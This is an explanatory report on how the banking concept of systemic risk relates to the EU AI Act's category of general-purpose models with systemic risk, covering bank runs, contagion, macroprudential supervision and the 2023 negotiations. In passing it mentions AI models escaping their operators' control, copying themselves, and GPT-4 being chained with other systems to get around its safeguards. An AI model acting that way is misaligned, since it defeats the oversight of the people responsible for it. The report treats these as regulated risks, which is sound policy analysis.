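# The financial concept of "systemic risk" in the regulation of general-purpose AI models

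## What systemic risk means in banking

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole financial system, rather than a single firm, breaks down and harms the wider economy. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the same phrase to the most advanced AI models and puts extra duties on the companies that develop them. Supervisors worry that one bank may bring down others, while their worry about an AI model is that it might help someone build a biological weapon or escape the control of the people who run it. It is not obvious why one phrase should cover both dangers, or whether methods built for banks can work on AI.

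This report uses four terms from AI regulation. A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Its provider is the company that develops it and places it on the market. The value chain runs from the provider through the firms that build on the model to the people who use their products. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and regulators use it as a rough proxy for what the model can do.

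### Why a bank is fragile

A small bank might have assets of 100, with 10 in cash and 90 in loans to households and firms. Depositors provided 92 of the funding and shareholders provided 8. The shareholders' 8 is the bank's capital, the amount it can lose before it owes more than it owns. If a tenth of the loans go bad and the bank recovers nothing on them, it loses 9 and is insolvent. A manufacturer with assets also worth 100, but with 50 of shareholders' money, would survive a loss five times as large.

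Banks are vulnerable because of the timing of withdrawals as well as their thin capital. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) explains that banks make loans they cannot quickly sell at a high price, and fund them with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Suppose our bank gets only 80 for every 100 of loans it sells in a hurry. If depositors ask for 30, it pays out its 10 in cash and sells loans with a face value of 25 to raise the other 20. The sale costs it 5, its capital drops to 3, and it survives. If they ask for 50, it has to sell 50 of loans to raise 40. That costs it 10, which is more than its capital, so the bank is insolvent even though every borrower is still paying on time. The bank in this example can survive withdrawals of up to 42. If all the depositors ask for their 92 at once, it can raise only 82, and the last in the queue lose money.

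A depositor who expects everyone else to stay can leave their money in the bank, but one who expects a run should withdraw early. Either expectation comes true if enough people share it. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 model) shows formally that ordinary deposit contracts have several equilibria (outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone), and that a run is one of them. Deposit insurance works by changing what depositors expect, since people who know that the state will repay them have no reason to rush to withdraw.

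A bank run can be very fast. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve, and the bank's managers expected another $100 billion to go the next day. The bank's total assets in 2021 were a little over $211 billion. California's regulator closed it on 10 March. The run was not purely a self-fulfilling panic, since the Federal Reserve found critical deficiencies in how the bank managed its liquidity and interest rate risk. It also admitted that its own supervisors had not grasped how serious these deficiencies were. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, reported that the Federal Reserve had hired outsiders to review the failure again.

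### From one failure to a systemic one

*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than some of its parts, as shown by most or all of the parts moving together. In banking, that means failures that cluster, within one country or across several. The definition depends on how failures are distributed and sets no threshold for harm, so the collapse of one enormous bank would not count if every other bank were untouched. This matters for the comparison with AI because a single model could contribute to a very large harm while every other model kept working normally.

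Kaufman and Scott found that economists use "systemic risk" to refer to at least three processes. In the first, a big shock hits nearly all banks at the same time. In the second, one bank defaults on what it owes another, whose loss exceeds its capital, so it defaults in turn on a third. In the third, one bank's failure makes people look hard at every bank with similar loans, and they pull their money out of all of them while they work out which ones are sound. Capital matters most in the second process, because a bank that can absorb the loss stops the chain of defaults. The less capital a bank has, the more likely it is both to fail and to pass its losses on.

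Kaufman and Scott read the evidence as showing that contagion has hardly ever destroyed a sound bank in the United States. Their strongest example is Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank when it failed in 1984. Nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor, but the staff of the House Banking Committee estimated what would have happened otherwise. If creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, 27 banks would have become insolvent, and if they had lost 10 cents, still more than twice the actual loss, none would have. Kaufman and Scott also cite a simulation based on interbank lending in early 1998, in which the largest borrower in the overnight market fails and its lenders lose 40 percent. Between two and six other banks then fail, together holding less than 1 percent of all bank assets.

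Those numbers are reassuring, but they count only losses on direct claims and leave out what frightened lenders and depositors might do in the meantime. Kaufman and Scott themselves report that trouble at one bank does spill over to others, almost always to banks with similar portfolios that face the same shock. They were also writing five years before the 2008 crisis. Similarity between banks seems to have been more dangerous than debts between them, and their evidence supports this narrower claim better than the claim that contagion is rare.

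Systemic risk is easily confused with systematic risk, which has an exact meaning. Systematic risk is the part of an investment's risk that comes from movements in the whole market, so an investor cannot remove it by holding many different shares. A portfolio can carry plenty of it in years when no bank is in danger. Gerald Dwyer, in the Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), attributed the difference in precision to the terms' origins, systematic risk in a theory of asset prices and systemic risk in policy discussions. The earliest title containing "systemic risk" that he found in the economics literature dated from 1994.

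Dwyer compared several definitions and was not very satisfied with any of them. In 2001 the Group of Ten, which brings together finance ministries and central banks from rich countries, had proposed a definition based on an event that triggers a loss of economic value or confidence in much of the financial system. Dwyer pointed out that an earthquake or a coup would qualify. He preferred Kaufman and Scott's wording because it separates the breakdown from its cause, though he conceded that "breakdown" is also hard to define. Lawmakers in another field can probably borrow such a loosely defined term more easily than one defined by a formula.

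### Sound firms and a sound system

However it is defined, systemic risk requires supervisors to look beyond individual banks. Microprudential supervision aims to keep each firm sound, chiefly to protect its depositors. Macroprudential supervision aims to keep the whole system stable, because financial crises reduce output and employment. Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, drew this contrast in a speech to supervisors, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000). He cited estimates that banking crises had directly cost more than 10 percent of GDP in over a dozen cases in the previous 15 years. Insured depositors got their money back but still bore losses as taxpayers and workers.

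Crockett thought that keeping every bank sound was more than financial stability required and might still not secure it. He was questioning the microprudential view, which he summarized as the belief that the system is stable as long as each and every institution is sound. An economy can withstand the occasional bank failure, and a supervisor who tries to prevent all of them ends up protecting badly run banks. The steps each bank takes to stay sound can also harm the others. In a recession, a careful bank tightens its lending standards. If every bank does so, firms that need credit fail, and the banks' existing loans get worse. Crockett observed that no supervisor would tell an individual bank to lend more freely in a recession for the good of the others, even though tightening by all banks can deepen the recession.

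Crockett compared the financial system to an investment portfolio in which each bank is one security. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation*, used the same comparison to explain how two kinds of supervisor would set safety standards. A microprudential supervisor sets a standard for each bank based on that bank's possible losses, and accepts whatever total results. A macroprudential supervisor starts from the loss the whole system can bear, then sets each bank's standard according to how much that bank adds to the system's losses. Only the macroprudential approach accounts for correlation between banks. If ten banks each have a 1 percent chance of failing, the danger to the system is much greater when they have all lent against the same kind of property, because they are more likely to fail together. Crockett believed that costly crises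 come from such common exposures more often than from one bank's collapse spreading to others. Borio acknowledged that real supervisors do some of both, and he drew the contrast sharply on purpose.

### Risk that comes from inside

Adding up the risks of individual banks also misses the risk that arises when banks react to one another. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish exogenous shocks, which arrive from outside a system, from endogenous risk, which the people in the system generate and amplify by reacting to one another. They use the example of the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. The engineers had apparently treated pedestrians as independent of one another, and the chance that a thousand people walking at random fall into step is practically nil. But when a bridge moves, everybody on it shifts their weight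 at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushes the bridge further and makes them correct harder. In later tests, the sway grew slowly with up to 156 people on the bridge, then sharply when ten more were added.

People in markets react to prices, and their reactions move prices. These reactions usually cancel out because one trader sells what another wants to buy, but they stop cancelling out when many firms follow the same rule. Danielsson and Shin's main example is the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds had adopted "portfolio insurance", a trading rule that imitates a put option, which is a contract that gains value as a share price falls. If Π is the option's value and p is the share price, the rate Δ = dΠ/dp is negative and becomes more negative as p falls. A fund that imitates the option has to sell |Δ| shares for each share it wants to protect, so it must sell more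 every time the price drops.

That works well enough for one small fund. By 1987, however, funds with about $100 billion were following formal programmes of this kind. Share prices fell by around 10 percent between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. Under their formulas, the funds should have sold about $12 billion over those days, but they sold only about $4 billion, so a large backlog of selling remained when the market opened on Monday the 19th. The $100 billion was only some 3 percent of the market, which raises doubts about whether it could have had such a large effect. Danielsson and Shin reply that the figure leaves out informal versions of the same behaviour, such as standing orders to sell once a price falls to a set level. That is plausible, but it also means that nobody knows how large the total was.

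They compare ordinary risk management to roulette, where nobody's bet affects the wheel, and say that a market in crisis is closer to poker. Past data are a decent guide to roulette but a poor one to a game in which the other players have changed their strategy, perhaps because they all bought the same risk software. Accounting rules can also make banks act more alike. Shin (2005) pointed out that when banks must record every price change on their balance sheets immediately, they all adjust at once.

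Supervisors' own rules can have this effect too. British life insurers normally had to show that they would remain solvent if share prices fell by another 25 percent. This test made sense for each insurer, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it could have forced all of them to sell shares into a falling market. The authorities suspended it for several weeks.

### What 2008 changed

Before 2008, systemic risk was mostly a subject for specialists at central banks and universities. The financial crisis made it hard to ignore. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, in *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, describe how firms responded to falling prices and rising measures of risk by cutting their exposures. This pushed losses onto other firms, which then cut their own exposures. Each cut looked prudent to the firm that made it, but firms that had looked sound individually did not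 make a sound system. The older account, in which a big firm drags down others, still applied. The BIS, in *The G-SIB framework*, stresses that several large international institutions failed or nearly failed, which strained the whole system and harmed the real economy. Lawmakers responded to both accounts, and in 2010 the EU wrote a definition of systemic risk into law.

Supervisors also had to decide which banks deserved the most attention, which meant separating the chance that a bank fails from the damage its failure would cause. The Basel Committee (2019), which sets international standards for bank supervision, measures a bank's global importance by the damage alone, so a very well-run bank with almost no chance of failing can still rank as the most important.

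Supervisors take the chance of failure into account when they set the capital surcharge, the extra capital that a systemically important bank must hold. Jiron, Passmore and Werman, in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, estimate one function for the probability of default and another for the loss to the system. The product of the two is the expected damage. If a small bank has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year and its failure would do 5 units of damage, its expected damage is 0.1 units. A large bank whose failure would do 100 units of damage must reduce its chance of failure to 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the small bank's, to have the same expected damage. Holding more capital makes failure less likely, and supervisors do not need to predict what would cause a failure.

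## How the term reached the AI Act

EU lawmakers were concerned about systemic risk in payment systems 26 years before they adopted the AI Act. The phrase is easy to trace within finance because each document usually cites the earlier one it relied on. The step from finance to AI is much harder to establish. One draft from November 2023 reads a lot like financial law, but by then an EU law on online platforms also used the phrase, so it could have come from either.

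### From payment systems to a legal definition

In the late 1980s, banks were setting up netting schemes, in which they cancel out what they owe one another and pay only the difference. Suppose bank A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 90. Paying separately would move 290, whereas with netting the only payment is 10 from A to C. This is cheaper, but it depends on courts upholding the netting if a bank goes bankrupt. B expects to pay and receive nothing, but if A fails before it pays and a court undoes the netting, B owes C the full 100 and has to claim the 100 that A owes it alongside A's other creditors.

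The central banks of the Group of Ten set up a committee to study these schemes. The BIS published its findings in the *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), which bankers call the Lamfalussy report after the committee's chairman. The committee concluded that netting could reduce systemic risk by shrinking banks' exposures, or increase it by hiding or concentrating them. It worried mainly about the chain of defaults that Kaufman and Scott later described, in which "one institution's failure will undermine the condition of others". It recommended that any netting scheme among several banks be able to finish the day's payments even if the bank that owed the most could not pay. The report came out four years before the earliest economics title containing "systemic risk" that Dwyer found, so central bankers were probably using the phrase before it was common among academics.

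The European Commission's *Proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive on Settlement Finality* (1996) traces the plan for the law back to the Lamfalussy report's findings on systemic risk. EU lawmakers credited the same report in the first recital of the Settlement Finality Directive (*Directive 98/26/EC*, 1998). (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons for a law.) The Directive makes netting binding even if a participant goes bankrupt, as long as the payment orders entered the system before the insolvency proceedings began. In the example above, A's failure would then cost C at most 10 and B nothing.

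The Directive gives the phrase legal force without defining it, so national authorities had to work out what it meant. A payment system normally needs at least three participants to qualify for protection, but a member state can extend the protection to an arrangement between two if it thinks systemic risk warrants this.

An official definition came only after the 2008 crisis. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked for guidance on how to tell which financial institutions and markets were systemically important. The International Monetary Fund, the BIS and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). The report found that most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic risk. It proposed defining it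 as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and that could seriously harm the real economy.

Both conditions exclude many events. A fall in share prices that causes a recession by making households poorer does not count unless it also disrupts a financial service, for example by weakening banks so that they lend less. A breakdown inside the financial system does not count either if it leaves the rest of the economy unharmed. The collapse of one enormous bank would count if it disrupted services badly enough, but it would not count under Kaufman and Scott's definition.

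The EU adopted a version of this definition in 2010, in *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010*, which created the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". The regulation clearly borrows from the 2009 report. Recital 9 names the report and repeats its three criteria for judging importance: size, substitutability (whether others could provide the same service) and interconnectedness. Recital 27 repeats the report's definition almost word for word, adding the internal market.

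At least one member of the European Parliament also seems to have worked from the 2009 text. *Activities of Ramón JÁUREGUI ATONDO related to 2009/0140(COD)*, a page on the parliamentary tracking website Parltrack, lists an amendment in which he proposed a definition nearly identical to that of the IMF, BIS and FSB. This shows that the 2009 definition was circulating among legislators, though not that his amendment produced the final wording. The EU has since reworded Article 2(c). In the new version, as summarized on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, the harm can fall on the real economy of the whole EU or of a single member state. The European Union (2019) consolidated text already includes this change, so the new definition was in force when lawmakers negotiated the AI Act.

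### Systemic risk outside finance

People used the term "systemic risk" outside finance well before the AI Act. In 2003 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a report on emerging systemic risks in fields such as health, transport and the environment. This usage keeps the idea that a system society depends on might break down, but the system need not involve banks. Someone writing rules for AI could therefore have picked up the term from outside finance.

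The term could also have come from the EU's own digital law. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create. It lists several kinds of risk, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health, but does not define what makes any of them systemic.

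Kutterer (2024) observed in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the technology sector had little experience of assessing systemic risk reliably. Platforms had submitted their first assessments only by the end of August 2023. The best clue she could find to the Commission's thinking was its published study of Russian disinformation. The study combined a judgement of how dangerous content was in its context with a measure of how many people it reached. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience needed for the risk to count as systemic.

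This is quite different from the financial concept, because a platform can create systemic risk in this sense while it is profitable and working as its owners intend, even if no other platform is in trouble. The 2010 Regulation also makes a public body, the European Systemic Risk Board, responsible for monitoring and assessing systemic risk, whereas the Digital Services Act has the company assess the risks it creates.

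It is unclear how much the drafters of the Digital Services Act took from finance. Kutterer makes the connection when she describes systemic risk in the financial sector as the risk of ripple effects that can reach a whole ecosystem. However, she cites Investopedia, an online guide to finance, and makes no claim about what the drafters had in mind. Her remark shows that a reader might link the two laws, which is much weaker evidence than the acknowledgments in the recitals of 1998 and 2010.

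### An AI Act without systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category of systemic risk. It sorted AI by use, banning a few uses, setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones and imposing transparency rules on some others. The Commission expected the high-risk category to cover no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications. A company that supplied a model for someone else's product only had to cooperate with the firm that built the product. According to Kutterer, officials were mostly thinking of models that did one task, such as classifying images.

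Anat Keller, Clara Martins Pereira and Martinho Lucas Pires, specialists in financial law, argued that the proposal's idea of high risk left out the systemic risk that AI might create in finance. Their chapter in Sousa Antunes, Freitas and colleagues' *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law* covers developments up to February 2023. They applied the criteria from 2009 to the handful of technology companies that supply AI to many banks, and concluded that these companies could themselves become systemically important, since banks are closely connected to them and cannot easily replace them. They also worried that banks using similar models, trained on similar data, would make the same decisions at the same time.

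Keller, Pereira and Pires considered whether the omission could be defended on the grounds that the Act should stay neutral between technologies, or that covering financial risk would be disproportionate. They rejected both defences, arguing that existing and proposed macroprudential rules did not deal with the problem either, and that the need to prioritize other kinds of risk did not justify leaving this one out. They would have preferred a broader definition of high risk.

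This was a direct attempt to bring the financial concept into the AI Act, but it had little in common with the category lawmakers added later in 2023, which covers the most capable general-purpose models in any sector. That category would not cover a modest credit-scoring model used by a hundred banks, although their shared reliance on it is the sort of common exposure that worried Crockett. If the drafters had meant to import systemic risk from finance, this would have been an obvious case to include.

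Meanwhile, the governments of the member states were negotiating the Act in the Council of the EU. The Slovenian presidency excluded general-purpose AI from the Act in 2021, and the French presidency brought it back in 2022. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and to leave the details for later. Kutterer pointed out that a provider could have avoided these requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

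The European Parliament moved more slowly, so it had more time to react to ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023 it voted for rules on "foundation models", a term for large models that others can adapt to many purposes. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. The Act would later call society-wide harms of this kind systemic, but the Parliament applied its rules to foundation models in general.

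### The negotiations of late 2023

By the autumn, the Council and the Parliament had to agree on one text. In October, Spain, which held the Council's presidency, proposed dividing models into tiers, with light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most powerful. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted what they called "mandatory self-regulation", with minimal requirements.

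Stanford CRFM, a research centre on foundation models, described the positions a few days before the final talks. The Parliament wanted binding requirements, the Commission had proposed two tiers, and the Council was still divided. Mistral AI, a French developer, complained about the cost of compliance, and the industry association DigitalEurope opposed tiers. An alliance of smaller European technology firms wanted requirements for model developers.

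Stanford CRFM proposed its own compromise, in which a model would enter the upper tier once it had a demonstrated "societal/systemic impact". The centre suggested measuring this by the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, users of those applications, or queries. Here "systemic" refers to how much of society relies on a model. This reliance is similar to a bank's size and interconnectedness, and has little to do with whether the model can do anything dangerous.

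The Commission circulated a compromise text on 19 November that may have introduced "systemic risk" into the negotiations. Kutterer reported that the Commission's proposals guided the final agreement, but they were still not public when she wrote in January 2024.

Nine days later the Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a full draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft created a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model could enter the class through its capabilities or its reach. The law would presume sufficient capabilities above a certain amount of training compute, and sufficient reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model. The Commission could also designate models. A provider could argue that its model did not present systemic risks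 despite meeting the test.

Providers in the class would have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattack. They could show compliance by following a code of practice. The presidency described the obligations in its proposal as very limited, presumably to reassure the governments that preferred self-regulation.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. Kutterer had to work from a compromise text dated 7 December, which the news site Contexte had leaked. That text kept the new class but cut its compute threshold to a tenth of the earlier figure and defined systemic risk quite differently.

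### Comparing the definitions

The table sets the definition in the 2010 Regulation beside those in the two AI drafts.

| | 2010 Regulation | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Compromise of 7 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Disruption in the financial system | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models |
| Likelihood of harm | "with the potential to have" | "with the potential to cause" | "actual or reasonably foreseeable" |
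| Kind of harm | "serious negative consequences" | "serious negative impact" | "negative effects" |
| What suffers | The internal market and the real economy | Products, capital, services and society as a whole, including national security, public policy and public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| Scale | No separate condition | No separate condition | Significant impact on the internal market because of the model's reach; able to spread at scale along the value chain |

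The November draft and the 2010 Regulation share a sentence pattern, in which a risk has the potential to have serious negative effects on the economy. The draft also mentions capital, which is an odd thing to single out in a definition of the dangers of AI. Whoever wrote the draft may well have been working from the financial definition.

But someone who knew EU law well and nothing about banking could also have written most of the overlapping language. Lawmakers based both laws on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows them to harmonize national rules for the sake of the internal market. Laws of this kind often refer to harm to that market. "Products, capital and services" closely resembles the treaty's list of what should move freely between member states. The treaty also allows member states to restrict free movement for reasons of public policy, public security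 and public health, and the November definition ends with nearly the same list.

Under the financial definition, something must first disrupt the financial system, and that disruption must then be able to harm the economy. The November draft goes straight from a model's capabilities to harm to society, without naming any system that has to fail in between. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would therefore qualify. The equivalent in finance would be to call the share-price fall described above systemic just because it caused a recession, which the 2009 report expressly ruled out.

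The resemblance in wording also lasted less than two weeks. By 7 December, "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" had replaced the phrase about potential. The November note uses almost the same expression in a recital about the Digital Services Act, where the Council of the EU describes the risks that platforms must look for as "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on democratic processes, civic discourse and elections. If shared wording is evidence of borrowing, the final negotiations moved the definition away from finance and towards platform law. The definition adopted in 2024, in Article 3(65) of the Act, stays close to the December text.

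### Where the phrase probably came from

The argument that lawmakers took the term directly from finance rests almost entirely on the wording of the November draft. When EU lawmakers took ideas about systemic risk from central bankers in 1998 and 2010, they said so in the recitals. The recitals on general-purpose models in the November note contain no such acknowledgment, which would have settled the question. They discuss the Digital Services Act at length and include a placeholder for more on the same subject. This makes borrowing from finance less likely but does not rule it out, because the recitals were unfinished and people do not always name their sources.

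The evidence for platform law is stronger. The November recitals state that a model built into a very large platform already falls under the platform rules, and that the provider should normally count as having met the corresponding duties in the AI Act. That would make little sense if "systemic risk" had unrelated meanings in the two laws. Both laws also require a company to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that stem from its own product, whereas the 2010 Regulation gives the task to a public body.

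Kutterer noticed the same pattern in the structure of the rules. The Digital Services Act sets basic duties for all platforms and extra ones for the largest, and the AI Act does the same for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable. She traced the provider's right to contest its classification to another platform law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates companies that control access to large platforms. The November test for reach seems to come from that law too, since both use a threshold of 10,000 business users.

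Platform law does not explain why the class is based on capabilities, however. A social network is a systemic concern because hundreds of millions of people use it, whereas a model could enter the new class before it had many users. The reason given in the November draft is that a highly capable model may raise systemic risks because its outputs "may not be known and understood" when its developer releases it. Researchers studying "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, had been making this argument throughout 2023, and it comes from neither platforms nor banks. They warned that training larger models could produce dangerous abilities nobody had predicted.

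The compute threshold supports the same conclusion. Kutterer cites a July 2023 paper on frontier models that suggested treating any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. The November draft used the same number. The number may instead have come from President Biden's October executive order on AI, but that order also addressed the dangers of the most powerful models.

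Kutterer thought the term was probably adopted because negotiators were short of time, a fierce debate about existential risk was under way, and the platform rules offered a similar concept. She criticized the result because there was no common method for defining systemic risk and it was unclear which risks were specific to advanced models. OpenAI had published a long list of risks for GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time, but most of them had already appeared in smaller models. One new risk was that GPT-4 could be chained with other systems to get around its safeguards. Others, such as a model copying itself, remained hypothetical.

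"Systemic risk" seems to have been partly a convenient label. The Act already used "high risk" for particular applications, so the negotiators needed another term for models that might be dangerous in any application. "Existential risk" would have committed them to one side of a bitter argument. "Systemic risk" was already in EU law, sounded serious and was vague enough for people with different fears to accept. It had to cover a wide range of risks. Kutterer's summary of the recital that accompanied the December deal includes false and discriminatory content and harm to democratic processes, which are familiar from platform law, as well as easier weapons development and self-replicating models, which come from the debate about frontier AI.

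Most plausibly, the phrase and the duties came from platform law, while worries about frontier models determined which models the class would cover. Finance may be a more distant source if the Digital Services Act's drafters had banking in mind, and the unpublished Commission text could reveal a more direct link. For now, an official or judge interpreting "systemic risk" in the AI Act has no good reason to treat the banking definition as its source. Anyone proposing to use a bank supervision tool on AI models has to show that it would work there, and cannot rely on the shared name.

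## What the AI Act counts as systemic risk, and which models it catches

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

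The definition helps determine which models carry extra duties and which dangers their providers must look for. If a harm falls outside the definition, a provider can leave it out of its assessment of systemic risks, even if its model causes a lot of that harm.

### Risks specific to the most capable models

Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. By contrast, the EU's 2010 definition of systemic risk in finance covers any disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the economy, whether it starts in the largest bank or in hundreds of small ones that have all lent against the same kind of property.

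It is hard to say what makes a risk "specific" to these capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) considered three readings in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Under the strictest, a kind of harm counts only if less advanced models cannot cause it at all. Very few kinds of harm would qualify, because older models could already give some help with cyberattacks and disinformation.

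On a more moderate reading, a risk counts as systemic if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. This fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose an older model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that does 1,000 units of damage. Its expected harm is 1 unit a year. If the newest model raises the chance to 1 in 100, the expected harm rises to 10 units a year, and the increase makes the risk systemic. Suppose both models also help employers screen job applicants, and each does 50 units of harm a year by discriminating. The risk of discrimination would not count as systemic, even though its expected harm is five times that of attacks using the newest model, because the newest model discriminates no more than the older one.

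The loosest reading requires only that the most advanced models have the capability, even if many others have it too. Writing text would qualify, and so would the harms that come with it, such as large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false output presented as fact).

Hacker and colleagues would have preferred a more open definition, but they concluded that the moderate reading is correct. They pointed out that the recitals describe systemic risk as increasing with capability. The Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as limited to the most advanced models. Their best argument is that the Act measures these capabilities by benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the ability to write a paragraph were enough to qualify.

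Borio's macroprudential supervisor also looks at what each institution adds, but does so by comparing the system's losses with and without a given bank, so ten banks that each add 50 units of expected loss all count. The moderate reading of the AI Act instead compares the newest models with less capable ones. It would exclude ten models that each do 50 units of harm if their predecessors did the same.

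### Why the definition mentions the market

A law about biological weapons and runaway software might not seem to need a reference to the Union market. The explanation lies partly in the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to, and they give it no general power to regulate dangerous technology. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rests mainly on the internal-market power in Article 114. (A separate article on personal data supports a few rules about police use of AI.)

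According to the recitals, some member states had already explored national rules for AI, and differing rules could split the market. If France prohibited a model that Germany allowed, a company could sell a product built on it only in Germany. A common rule removes that obstacle, and lawmakers can use it to protect health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council relied on Article 114 again when they amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

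This history doesn't settle what "impact on the Union market" means. Hacker and colleagues considered a narrow reading, in which the impact has to be commercial, and a broad one, in which the market includes the rights and legal protections that EU law has built into it. Suppose a model produces false claims that change the result of an election without costing any company money. This is a systemic risk on the broad reading but probably not on the narrow one.

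They preferred the broad reading, which has good support in the Act. One of the Act's aims is to protect fundamental rights, and the recital that gives examples of systemic risk includes harm to democratic processes. They admitted that the wording is inconclusive, because the definition still seems to require an impact on the market as well as the harm. They noted that the Digital Services Act is also based on Article 114 but has no such condition. The reference to the market is therefore understandable given Article 114, but the drafters could have left it out.

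The 2010 financial definition covers harm to the market and the real economy, which suits a law about finance, where the harm is largely economic. Under the AI Act, harm to health or rights counts only if it also affects the market. This condition hardly matters for the worst dangers, since an engineered pandemic would close factories and borders. It matters more for serious but thinly spread harms, such as discrimination or environmental damage, whose effect on the market is difficult to measure.

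### How a risk spreads

The value-chain condition seems to be the part of the definition closest to financial contagion. If a provider supplies a model to 200 firms, and each firm builds a product with 10,000 users, a flaw in the model can reach 2 million people. Hacker and colleagues called this vertical spread and contrasted it with the horizontal spread of harmful content among social network users.

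Contagion between banks is also horizontal, since it passes from one to the next. But the 200 firms can all suffer from the same flaw without doing business with one another, which is closer to common exposure.

The condition fits deliberate misuse less well. If someone uses a provider's own chatbot to plan an attack, the harm has not passed through any other firm. A lawyer could reasonably reply that the risk only has to be capable of spreading, and that the same dangerous ability is available in every product built on the model. But this argument relies on the ability spreading rather than the harm, whereas in finance the losses or the panic spread.

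Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, drew a different contrast with finance. He described financial systemic risk as endogenous, arising from failures within a network of institutions and markets. In his view, the risks of general-purpose AI are both endogenous and exogenous, because many of them arise when a model interacts with society.

In finance, the shock behind a systemic risk can come from inside or outside the system, a point Hacker and colleagues took from the finance literature. The big shock in Kaufman and Scott's first kind of systemic risk can be external, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 were for British insurers. Danielsson and Shin used the word "endogenous" for the way people inside a system amplify a shock, wherever it began.

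Carey's claim that the AI Act shifts attention from the internal workings of a system to effects on society is better supported. Like the November 2023 draft, the final definition does not require the AI industry or any other system to break down first.

### Which dangers the law covers

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page contains the Act's own examples. They start with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious harm to public health, and go on to damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital then adds a list drawn from international discussions:

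- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over a model whose behaviour departs from what people intend
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, disinformation and violations of privacy
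- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, community or field of activity

The chain reaction would be familiar to a banking supervisor, but it is only one example among many, and the recital does not make the other risks depend on it. The recital also names conditions that affect how large a risk is, including how the provider releases the model, what tools the model can use and whether someone can remove its safeguards.

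Hacker and colleagues explain that Appendix 1 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 begins with five broad types of risk taken from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then specifies four risks that every provider following this part of the Code has to assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

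The appendix repeats the Act's three conditions as essential features of a systemic risk. It adds features that can contribute to one, such as the speed of the harm, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal. These help a provider recognize a systemic risk, but a risk can qualify without them. Speed and compounding are also features of bank runs.

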